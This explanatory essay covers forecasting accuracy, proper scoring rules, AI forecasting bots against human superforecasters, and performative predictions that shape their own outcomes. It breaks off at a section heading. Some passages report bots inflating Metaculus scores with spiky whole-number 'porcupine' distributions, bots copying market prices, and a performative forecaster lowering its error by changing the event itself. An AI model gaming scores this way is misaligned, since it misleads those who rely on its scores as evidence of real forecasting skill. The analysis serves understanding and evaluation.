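# Accuracy as the goal of forecasting algorithms, and what changes when forecasts shape the outcome

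## What counts as an accurate forecast?

A forecasting algorithm uses data to predict something nobody has observed yet, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, whether a borrower will repay a loan, or whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. The prediction is usually a probability. People build, tune and choose among these algorithms with accuracy as the goal. Much of the theory of accuracy comes from meteorologists, whose forecasts don't affect the weather.

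Many other forecasts are about people, who may read the forecast or be affected by decisions that a bank or clinic bases on it. An election forecast may keep some voters at home, and a high risk estimate may prompt a doctor to start treatment. In such cases the forecast helps produce the outcome that will later be used to grade it, and it is no longer obvious that accuracy is a sensible goal, or even what aiming for it would involve. Working on that problem requires a few tools from the easier case, where the forecast does not affect the outcome.

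### Probability forecasts

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain in Denver today at 30%, and it rains. The rain does not show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast allowed for rain. A dry day would not have shown it to be right either, since forecasts of 20% and 45% also allow for a dry day. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so judging any other forecast requires a record of many forecasts.

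There is also some dispute about what the 30% refers to. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), treats it as the forecaster's degree of belief, given the available information, and is wary of speaking of the "true" probability of rain on a particular day. One could try to define that probability as the share of wet days among all days alike in every relevant respect, but Dawid doubts that anyone could pick out those days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on them. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, assumes that each patient in a medical study has a true risk, but adds that nobody can observe it, because hospital staff see only whether the patient came back.

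The algebra is simplest if we assume, as Hoessly does, that the event has a true chance, R. The forecaster reports a probability, p. A reader who agrees with Dawid can, for most purposes, treat R as the best probability that the available information would support.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies. It should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Real forecasts can be poorly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with good calibration. When the forecast was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts did distinguish wetter days from drier ones, but the highest probabilities were far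 too high.

Calibration is only part of accuracy. If it rains in a town on 300 days out of 1,000, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is a second forecaster who says "90%" on 250 mornings, when it rains on 225 of those days, and "10%" on the other 750, when it rains on 75. But the first forecaster gives a farmer deciding when to cut hay no information that an almanac would not.

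Dawid makes this point about anyone who always states the long-run rate. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe forecasts taken from the historical climate record as "calibrated by construction" but often lacking in sharpness. By sharpness they mean how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no event is how close they come to 0% or 100%. Sharpness alone is worthless, since anyone can state every forecast as a certainty. Gneiting and Raftery endorse making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

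### Scoring rules

A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known, and a well-chosen rule gives credit for calibration and for sharpness in a single number. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, treat it as a penalty, so that lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery treat it as a reward, which only flips the sign.)

The most common scoring rule by far is squared error. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is (p − y)². A forecast of 70% therefore gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The average penalty over a set of forecasts is called the Brier score, after Brier, who wrote the 1950 paper. He added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures are double those of the version commonly used today. His paper included ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the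 ten occasions, for which the forecaster's score was about 0.10 on today's version. Forecasting 30% every time would have been calibrated, but would have scored worse, at 0.21, because it doesn't distinguish one occasion from another.

The main alternative to squared error is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast receives a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most on confident misses. Squared error never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if a forecaster gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens.

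Now suppose that an event's true chance is 70%. A forecaster who reports 70% can expect a squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The same sum for some other reports:

| Report | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it doesn't | Expected squared error | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
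| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

The best report is 70% under either rule. Exaggerating to 90% lowers the penalty on the 70% of occasions when the event happens, but the higher penalty on the other occasions outweighs this gain. A scoring rule is *proper* if no other report has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher one. Both of these rules are strictly proper.

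Some reasonable-looking rules reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square, an honest forecast of 70% for the same event would have an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% would have one of only 0.30. A forecaster who wanted a good score would therefore claim to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery warn against the closely related linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They call it improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

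Propriety matters for honesty as well as for grading. Forecasters don't know R, so they can only calculate expected penalties from their own beliefs. Under a proper rule, they minimize the expected penalty by reporting those beliefs. Brier proposed his score to remove the incentive for weather forecasters to "hedge". Under earlier schemes, they could improve their marks by studying how each possible forecast would affect the score instead of studying the weather.

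### The two parts of expected error

The expected squared error in the table comes from one formula, R(1 − p)² + (1 − R)p². Multiplied out, this is R − 2Rp + p², and adding and subtracting R² turns it into

expected squared error = R(1 − R) + (R − p)²

The first term is the event's own uncertainty, which remains even when the forecaster knows the true chance exactly. It is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. It is 0.09 at a chance of 10% or 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain. The second term is the forecaster's error. In the 70% example, the first term is 0.21 in every row, and the second is zero for a report of 70%, 0.04 for 90% and 0.09 for 100%.

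The split also shows what calibration missed in the rainy town. Suppose the second forecaster's 90% and 10% were the true chances of rain on those days. That forecaster makes no mistakes and can expect an error of 0.09, all from uncertainty in the weather. The forecaster who always says 30% is 60 points too low on 250 days and 20 points too high on the other 750. Squared and averaged, those mistakes add 0.12 to the 0.09, for a total of 0.21. A calibration check doesn't detect them because they cancel out in the long-run frequency.

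In real data, the first term can be much larger than the second. Hoessly simulated patients with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and forecasts that matched each risk exactly still scored about 0.167. Random errors of up to 20 percentage points in either direction raised the score only to 0.179. In another simulated population, forecasts that were 10 percentage points too high for everybody scored 0.064. That is a much better score than the exact forecasts received, because the outcomes in this population were easier to predict. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population and context.

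Squared error is one of many scoring rules that split this way. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how proper scoring rules grew during the 1970s into a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage used them as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. He also gave a recipe for producing them, which Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous. In penalty form, the recipe starts with a curve over the possible values of R that bends downward everywhere, like an arch. For squared error the arch is R(1 − R). A straight line touches the arch at the reported probability p, and the line's height at R is the expected penalty for reporting p when the true chance is R. Because the arch bends downward, the line never dips below it, so the penalty is lowest when p = R, where the line and arch meet.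 The arch's height at R is the event's own uncertainty, and the gap between line and arch is the penalty added by the forecast's error, which for squared error is exactly (R − p)². A different arch yields a different proper rule, and (some technical conditions aside) every proper rule arises this way.

### The assumption that the event stays put

All of this assumes that R does not depend on p. In the table, the report changes from row to row, but the chance of the event stays at 70%. Under this assumption, the forecaster cannot change the first term of the split and can shrink the second only by reporting something closer to the true chance. So a lower expected error always means a better forecast of the same event.

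When the forecast is about rain, this hardly seems like an assumption. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that earlier work on proper scoring assumes predictions do not influence the events they are about. If they do, the forecaster can change the first term too. By Hoessly's arithmetic, a forecast that misses the true chance by 10 points adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, whatever the true chance is. But if the true chance rises from 10% to 20%, the expected error rises by 0.07, even if the forecast is perfect both before and after. Hoessly is concerned with comparisons between groups of patients, but the same arithmetic applies to a forecaster who can influence the event. Lowering its chance from 20% to 10% would reduce the expected error seven times as much as correcting a ten-point mistake.

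Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the prediction. Such a forecast is *performative*, meaning it influences the outcome it predicts. It is *self-fulfilling* if its use brings about the predicted outcome, for example if a high published probability of a run leads depositors to withdraw their money. It is *self-defeating* if its use makes the predicted outcome less likely, for example if the same probability prompts the central bank to lend the bank enough cash to prevent a run.

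## Why do forecasting algorithms end up aiming at accuracy?

A newspaper that forecasts bank runs may want its forecasts to be accurate, but it may also want more readers or want the bank to survive. The newspaper's motives don't determine what its algorithm aims at, because people use "the goal of an algorithm" to mean three different things.

The *purpose* of an algorithm is what the people who build it or pay for it want. Its *training objective* is the number that a computer program lowers or raises by adjusting the algorithm. Its *tendency* is the result the finished algorithm's outputs keep producing across a wide range of circumstances, including some its designers never tested. A thermostat, for example, has a tendency to bring a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, even though it has no desires.

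Accuracy can be what an algorithm's owners want, what it is trained for, or what the finished program tends toward, without being the other two. Suppose a hospital wants accurate estimates of its patients' risks, but its programmers train the algorithm to minimize the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. That penalty favors a report of 100% for an event with a 70% chance, so the hospital will get an algorithm that claims certainty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a video platform that gives prominent places to the videos its model predicts a visitor will like. Such a platform may train its model purely for accuracy about past clicks, while its owners want people to keep watching and the finished model is badly wrong about next year's visitors. A firm that bets on elections might want only money and tune its program only for profit. But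 to keep winning, the program has to estimate chances better than the people on the other side of the bets, so it will tend toward accuracy, at least on the questions it bets on.

### How training lowers error

Most forecasting algorithms come from *supervised learning*, in which a program fits a model to past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loans, 500 to borrowers who had missed a payment before and 500 to borrowers with clean records. In the first group 150 borrowers defaulted, and in the second 25 did. The simplest useful model has two adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, which are the forecast probabilities of default for each group. Both might start at 50%.

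The training program runs the model on the past loans and compares each forecast with what happened. It computes the *loss*, a penalty such as squared error, for each forecast and averages it over all 1,000 loans. For each parameter, it works out how steeply the average loss would rise or fall if the parameter increased slightly. Then it moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process.

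In this example, the slope for each parameter equals the current forecast minus the actual default rate. If the program subtracts half the slope from each parameter, it halves the remaining gap at every step. The forecast for borrowers who had missed a payment goes from 50% to 40%, 35% and 32.5%. The forecast for the others goes from 50% to 27.5%, then to about 16% and about 11%. The average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.159, 0.136 and 0.131. Its minimum is 0.129, which it reaches when the forecasts equal the actual default rates of 30% and 5%.

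Larger models work in much the same way, but they can have billions of parameters, each affecting the forecasts for many cases.

This procedure uses only loans that already have outcomes. It lowers the average penalty on those loans, and the bank relies on new borrowers resembling the old ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the theoretical aim as minimizing Risk(θ, D), the expected loss of a model with parameters θ on cases drawn from a population D. They point out that machine learning has mostly treated D as fixed, whatever the model predicts.

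### Why the lowest loss belongs to the conditional probability

Training moved toward the two default rates because those forecasts minimize average squared error. Let x be everything the model receives about a case, and let q be the *conditional probability* of the outcome given the inputs, meaning its probability among cases with that x. Let f be the model's forecast for those cases. Their expected squared error is lowest when f = q. The average loss over the whole population is an average of the expected losses at the different values of x, so a model that is free to give each x its own forecast minimizes the average loss by forecasting q for every x.

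The expected logarithmic score is also lowest when f equals q. At x it is −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f), and its slope as f increases is (1 − q)/(1 − f) − q/f, which is negative when f is below q, zero when they are equal, and positive when f is above q. The expected absolute error, by contrast, is q + (1 − 2q)f, a straight line in f, so the hospital's algorithm would minimize it by forecasting 0% if q is below a half and 100% if q is above it.

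The conditional probability depends on which inputs the model uses. If a bank knows only that a borrower missed a payment, the best forecast for her might be 30%. If the bank also recorded income, it could split the group of borrowers who missed a payment, and the best forecast for her might be 15% or 50%. Two models with different inputs can therefore give different forecasts for the same person, and each can be the best forecast given its inputs.

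The model also has to be flexible enough. If it had a single parameter for all 1,000 borrowers, training would set every forecast to the overall default rate, 17.5%. Training needs enough cases, too. If only three past borrowers share some combination of inputs, and all three repaid, a forecast of 0% gives the lowest loss on those records, but three cases are too few to justify it.

### Different penalties, different forecasts

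When a forecast is a single number instead of a probability, the choice of penalty matters even more. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, gives the example of a garden where each flower has five petals, any number of which may have spots. Among the 35 flowers so far, the average number of spotted petals is 3.2, the median is 4, and the most common number is 5. Three people with the same information and beliefs could make different forecasts for the next flower because they have different goals. Someone who wants to minimize squared error should say 3.2, though no flower can have 3.2 spotted petals. Someone who wants to minimize absolute error should say 4, and someone who wants the best chance of being exactly right should say 5.

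Dietvorst ran 16 studies of what ordinary people want from such predictions. When about 250 participants predicted the number of petals on the next flower, 68% answered within half a petal of 5. In another study, participants saw how many days a week 37 office workers bought lunch, with peaks at zero and five days. The average was 2.43, but 28% of participants predicted about zero for the next worker and 33% predicted about five. Participants who did better on a short numeracy test were more likely to choose one of the peaks, which Dietvorst takes as evidence that people who chose a peak weren't simply confused.

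Participants also preferred models that behaved this way. In one experiment, they watched two models make nine predictions each and then chose one to make a further prediction that would determine their bonus. The first model, which minimized squared error, was off by one on eight occasions and by eight on the ninth. The second was exactly right eight times and then off by nine. About 87% chose the second model, although both had the same expected bonus. In a follow-up, Dietvorst deducted a cent for each unit of squared error, so participants would earn about $1.07 on average with the first model and about $1.01 with the second. Again, 87% chose the second.

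People care about the size of errors as well as exact hits. In one comparison, 92% chose a model that was always off by one over a model that was right twice in ten tries but otherwise off by four or eight. Dietvorst's explanation is that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The experiments show that a developer can minimize the standard loss perfectly and still produce a model that many users would reject. They involved online workers and single-number predictions, so they don't show how a doctor or a central banker would choose between two sets of probabilities.

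In one study, participants could use either their own predictions or a model's. Their own were off by 1.77 on average, and the model's by 1.00. Only 36% used the model when it was always off by one, but 51% used it when it was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half.

### Selection by tournaments, markets and users

Dietvorst's participants looked at finished models and kept the ones they liked. This kind of selection puts a second pressure on forecasting algorithms, separate from training, and it works even when the models weren't trained to forecast events. It doesn't change any parameters, but it determines which systems stay in use, attract money and get imitated.

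Forecasting tournaments select algorithms by their scores. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of them for *bots*, programs that submit forecasts automatically. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), developers compete for $175,000 in prizes a year. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

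Metaculus also compares a team of bots with a team of ten "Pros", people it recruits for their records on the site. On a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the Pros gave, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. If the Pros gave 70% to what happened and the bots gave 57%, the bots score about −20. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of all 274 bots in the following tournament averaged −12.08, while a team of only the ten best averaged −0.26, nearly matching the Pros.

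Some of any winner's lead is luck, since one bot would come first even if all 274 were equally good. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the organizers guarded against this by choosing the ten bots based on their scores on one set of questions and comparing them with the Pros on another.

Markets select forecasting algorithms by profit. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a company called FutureSearch, which bets when its AI disagrees with the market, had gained 6% since June 2026 on an initial $100,000. A developer at a rival, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. With so many traders on the market, a result that exceptional probably reflects some luck too. Profit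 is also a slightly different target from accuracy, because a forecaster who always agrees with the market price might be very accurate but would have no reason to bet.

Paying customers also select for accuracy. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they can act fast on anything they expect to make money from.

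Developers apply the same pressure before anyone else sees the system. According to the Hindustan Times, they can give a bot a snapshot of old data, ask it about an event that has since happened, change its instructions, and try again as often as they like. But information about the outcome can leak into the test. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, cautions against trusting claims that bots match the best humans when those claims rest on questions that had already resolved.

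### Accurate about text or accurate about events?

Most of these bots use large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is first trained to forecast text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training lowers the logarithmic penalty on the one that came next. By the argument above, the ideal result is the conditional probability of the next word given the text so far.

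Such a model is accurate about text, which is different from being accurate about events. Suppose the text is a newspaper column from early 2007 that begins, "Over the next two years, house prices will". If most columnists at the time would have continued with "rise", the lowest loss goes to a model that gives "rise" a high probability. The later crash doesn't count against it. Of course, books and news reports also contain a great deal about what did happen, so a model trained on them picks up much that is useful for forecasting. But its loss never compares a forecast with an event. (Companies then train the model further to make it a helpful assistant, which is a different objective again.)

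A developer can instead train the model on events, using *reinforcement learning*. The model reads a question, writes out some reasoning and gives a probability. The training program looks up the outcome, which the model hasn't seen, and computes a score. It then adjusts the parameters to make the kind of reasoning that scored well more likely. If the score is squared error, the forecast that minimizes expected loss is now the probability of the event itself, given the question and whatever the model has read.

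Events provide much less feedback than text. A page of text supplies hundreds of words to predict, but a question about an election supplies only one outcome, which may be misleading. Even a forecast that correctly gives an event a 70% chance gets the worse of its two possible scores three times in ten. Training therefore needs many resolved questions to distinguish good reasoning from luck.

Many successful forecasting bots don't depend on such training. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical product as a general-purpose model plus a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process. The blog's author asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five it answered 7%. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller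 ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and passes their reasoning to another model for a final answer.

Scaffolds seem to matter more than they used to. Metaculus enters its own bots, which search the internet and then use a prompt of about 30 lines. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best of these came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. The underlying model still matters too, since more reasoning led to better results in all eight pairs where Metaculus ran the same model with more and with less of it.

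A bot of this kind was trained largely to predict text accurately, but its maker wants it to forecast events accurately or make money from them. Much of its tendency to forecast events well comes from the scaffold and from developers keeping the versions that scored best.

### How the bots compare with people

The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against a group of them. The institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

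In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute acknowledged that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

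Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people in the 2024 test mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objection is fair.

Metaculus's comparison has the advantage that people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with each other. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' answers. Wilson gives the results since 2024:

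| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson's latest figure, published in December 2026, is roughly the difference between giving a probability of 70% and 69.8% to the outcome that occurred. It is tiny compared with the variation between questions. The best individual people were still ahead of the best bots, but by less than before. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

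On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens Cup results to exhibition matches but concludes that AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

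On short-term questions with clear answers, the best bots are probably about as good as the best people. It's less certain how they compare on other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But it notes that AI did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?"

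### Better scores without better forecasts

Training and selection both favor systems that score well, and a system can sometimes improve its score without knowing anything more about the event. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes an example from Metaculus, where forecasters answer numerical questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, by spreading probability over a range. Metaculus initially set up some of these questions as if any value were possible, including 61.4 aircraft. Some bot makers noticed and had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, producing a spiky graph that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This inflated the bots' scores, although everyone already knew that Airbus delivers only whole aircraft. The Pros, who had to enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen, couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions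 to a format that allows only whole numbers.

Copying market prices is harder to rule out. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and systems may see the current market price. Good Judgment cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examines the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found none that had clearly beaten the price. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

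Copying an accurate market price is a good way to lower expected error, and neither squared error nor the logarithmic score penalizes it. If the purpose is to learn something that the price doesn't already reflect, a system that copies the price will fail, even though its score will be excellent.

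## How can a forecast change the event it is about?

A forecast can greatly affect the event it is about, though one from a bot that copies a market price rarely does. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948 and illustrated it with a parable about a bank. Depositors believe that a sound bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails, and the depositors conclude that their belief was correct.

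Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, quoted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011), begins with "a false definition of the situation". This leads people to behave in a new way, and their behavior makes the false belief come true. Merton mainly had racial discrimination in mind. White Americans believed that black Americans were intellectually inferior, gave them inadequate schools, and so produced the poor results that seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs isn't sure that this example fits the definition, which requires the belief to help cause the behavior. He suspects that the belief was mostly an excuse for hatred and fear. If so, changing it would not have produced better schools.

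### From forecast to outcome

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break the process into four elements: someone treats the forecast as credible, someone uses it, the system it concerns is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome happens as a result.

Suppose a bank's model gives a borrower a high risk of default. The loan officers may find this credible because the model has a good record, but they may also accept it because the bank's procedures require a risk estimate and they have no other. King and Mertens stress that people often rely on a forecast for reasons unrelated to the evidence behind it. The bank then uses the forecast to charge a higher interest rate. It doesn't have to publish the forecast, and a computer can set the rate automatically. The higher rate raises the borrower's monthly payments, and if she defaults because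 she can't afford them, the forecast has fulfilled itself.

A forecast can change what people do without changing the event it is about. On the night of the 2018 US House elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) report in *Projecting Confidence* that the odds of a Republican victory on a betting market then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Traders apparently found the forecast credible and acted on it, but their trades had no obvious way of changing who won the House.

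Unlike Merton, King and Mertens don't require the forecast to be false at the outset. It can be hard to say what "false" would mean. Biggs gives the example of police who expect a crowd to turn violent and attack it, and the crowd then fights back. He doubts that it makes sense to ask whether the crowd was peaceful all along. It's easier to ask what the crowd would have done if the police had shown restraint.

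Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened, thinking that their belief merely reflected reality. King and Mertens leave this condition out. In one of their examples, doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support, knowing that the patient will die as a result. The broader definition is more useful for studying algorithms, because a scoring rule gives a forecast the same score whether or not anyone understood what caused the outcome.

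A probability forecast can change the event's chance, R. If a forecast leads a lender to charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate raises the borrower's chance of default from 20% to 30%, the forecast has had an effect even if she repays. A forecast of 30% would match the new chance exactly, but a match doesn't show that the forecast caused anything, since a rain forecast can match the chance of rain without affecting it.

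### Changing the event or changing its measurement

A teacher who expects a student to do well might set harder exercises, which teach the student more. Or the teacher might change nothing in class but mark the student's essays more generously. Either way the student gets the high grade that the teacher expected, but only the harder exercises improve the student's work. King and Mertens call the effect on the student *substantive* and the effect on the marking *interpretive*. The interpretive effect requires some room for judgment, and there is very little when the forecast is that a student will answer at least 40 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly.

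The distinction explains why sending more police to an area can increase its recorded crime rate. Suppose two similar neighborhoods each have 100 crimes a month, of which the police normally record 30. A program forecasts a high crime rate in one neighborhood, so a captain doubles the patrols there, and the police now record 50. The residents' behavior hasn't changed, but their neighborhood's recorded crime rate is now two-thirds higher than the other's. If the program is graded on recorded crime, as such programs usually must be, its forecast looks accurate.

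Biggs would not count the generous teacher as a case of self-fulfilling prophecy, because his definition requires the student to actually become what the teacher expected. A teacher who only perceives an improvement is showing confirmation bias. The dispute largely disappears once the forecast specifies the quantity it predicts. For example, extra patrols can fulfill a forecast of recorded crime without fulfilling a forecast of actual crime.

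### Would the outcome have happened anyway?

Suppose a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail within a month, and it does. If the bank was sound and would have survived without the article, King and Mertens call the forecast *transformative* because it changed the outcome.

Now suppose the bank had made so many bad loans that regulators would have closed it two weeks after the run. The run still caused the failure, so the forecast was self-fulfilling, but the bank would have failed by the end of the month even without the run. King and Mertens call this an *operative* self-fulfilling prophecy. They compare it to a bonfire that starts a forest fire just before lightning would have started one.

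In another version, regulators discover a fraud and close the bank on the morning the article appears, before any depositor arrives. The depositors are already on their way and would have brought the bank down if the regulators hadn't closed it. The forecast guarantees the failure without causing it, so King and Mertens call it *self-securing* rather than self-fulfilling.

A scoring rule gives the newspaper the same score in all of these cases, because it made the same forecast and the bank failed each time. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the article.

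Biggs reviews historians' research on whether real bank runs ruined sound banks. In the American panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened were statistically indistinguishable from banks that escaped trouble, which suggests that runs did hit sound banks. In the 1920s, some states insured deposits, which by one estimate halved the number of suspensions due to runs. But a suspended bank can reopen, and there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent ones. Studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his parable, found that the banks that failed already differed from the survivors in fundamental ways. Runs may have hastened the end of many weak banks, but sound banks ruined by a rumor, like the one in Merton's parable, seem to have been unusual.

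### Self-defeating forecasts

A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts a small country road will be faster after a concert, because an accident has partly blocked the main road. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and the country road takes 20 plus a minute for every 30 extra cars. If 600 drivers follow the app's advice, the country road takes 40 minutes. The 20-minute forecast was correct when the app issued it, and it would have been only a minute off if 30 drivers had followed it.

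Drivers want that forecast to be right, but many people who use forecasts hope to make them wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. Staff give high-risk patients extra follow-up care so they won't have to come back. Similarly, some American school districts forecast which students are unlikely to graduate and offer them help.

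A forecast's score can get worse when the forecast leads someone to improve the outcome. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of graduating and the school's model reports exactly 40%. If the school does nothing, the expected squared error is 0.24. If it provides a good tutor who raises the chance to 80%, the expected error of the original forecast rises to 0.32. If it instead puts the student in less demanding classes and this cuts the chance to 20%, the expected error falls to 0.20, the best score of the three, even though the student is least likely to graduate.

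The example also shows that whether a forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on what people do with it. A high estimate of a patient's risk of death might lead one team to try a stronger treatment and another to withdraw treatment.

### Changing the inputs

Forecasts can affect the information that goes into the next forecast, as well as outcomes and the way people record them. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a bank's model can affect both the outcome and the information it uses. A higher interest rate can make a borrower more likely to default, and applicants who know roughly how the model works may change their payment patterns before they apply, to get a lower estimate of their risk.

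The standard mathematical account of this behavior, *strategic classification*, assumes that each applicant weighs the benefit of changing a feature against the cost. If the applicant's original features are x, they choose new features x′ that maximize

benefit of x′ − cost of moving from x to x′

In the loan example, the benefit is 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers often assume that the cost grows with the square of the change. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least $5,000 in savings, and the cost of raising a balance by d dollars is (d/2,000)². An applicant who is $1,000 short faces a cost of 0.25, which is less than the benefit, so she borrows the money from a relative for a week. An applicant who is $3,000 short faces a cost of 2.25 and doesn't try. The bank will now see a cluster of applicants with exactly $5,000, many of whom really have between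 $3,000 and $5,000.

Nobody's chance of repaying has changed in this example, but the bank's model learned its default rates from people who really had $5,000, so its forecasts for this group will probably be too optimistic. Other adjustments do affect the outcome. An applicant who takes a second job reports a higher income and has more money to repay the loan. A bank that sees only the forms can't easily tell which applicants have become safer, and it may wait years to find out who defaults.

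The borrowed savings are a case of Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kehrenberg and colleagues caution against treating every influential forecast as another instance of it. Drivers who crowd onto the country road make the forecast fail, but they are trying to get home, not to manipulate the app. A borrower who can't afford a high interest rate isn't trying to manipulate a forecast either.

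Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Fybish and Susnjak call these changes *exogenous* and give the example of an ageing population, which would alter a hospital's patients whatever software the hospital used. They distinguish these from *performative drift*, which the model causes. A triage program might affect what time patients arrive without changing the link between symptoms and illnesses, but extra care for patients with a high risk of readmission changes the link between their features and the outcome.

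These causes can be hard to separate. If defaults rise from 5% to 8% in the year after a bank introduces a model, the cause could be a recession or the interest rates based on the model's forecasts. The bank can't tell which from that year's records alone. It would need to compare these borrowers with similar ones, ideally chosen at random, whose interest rates didn't depend on the forecast.

### Experiments in classrooms

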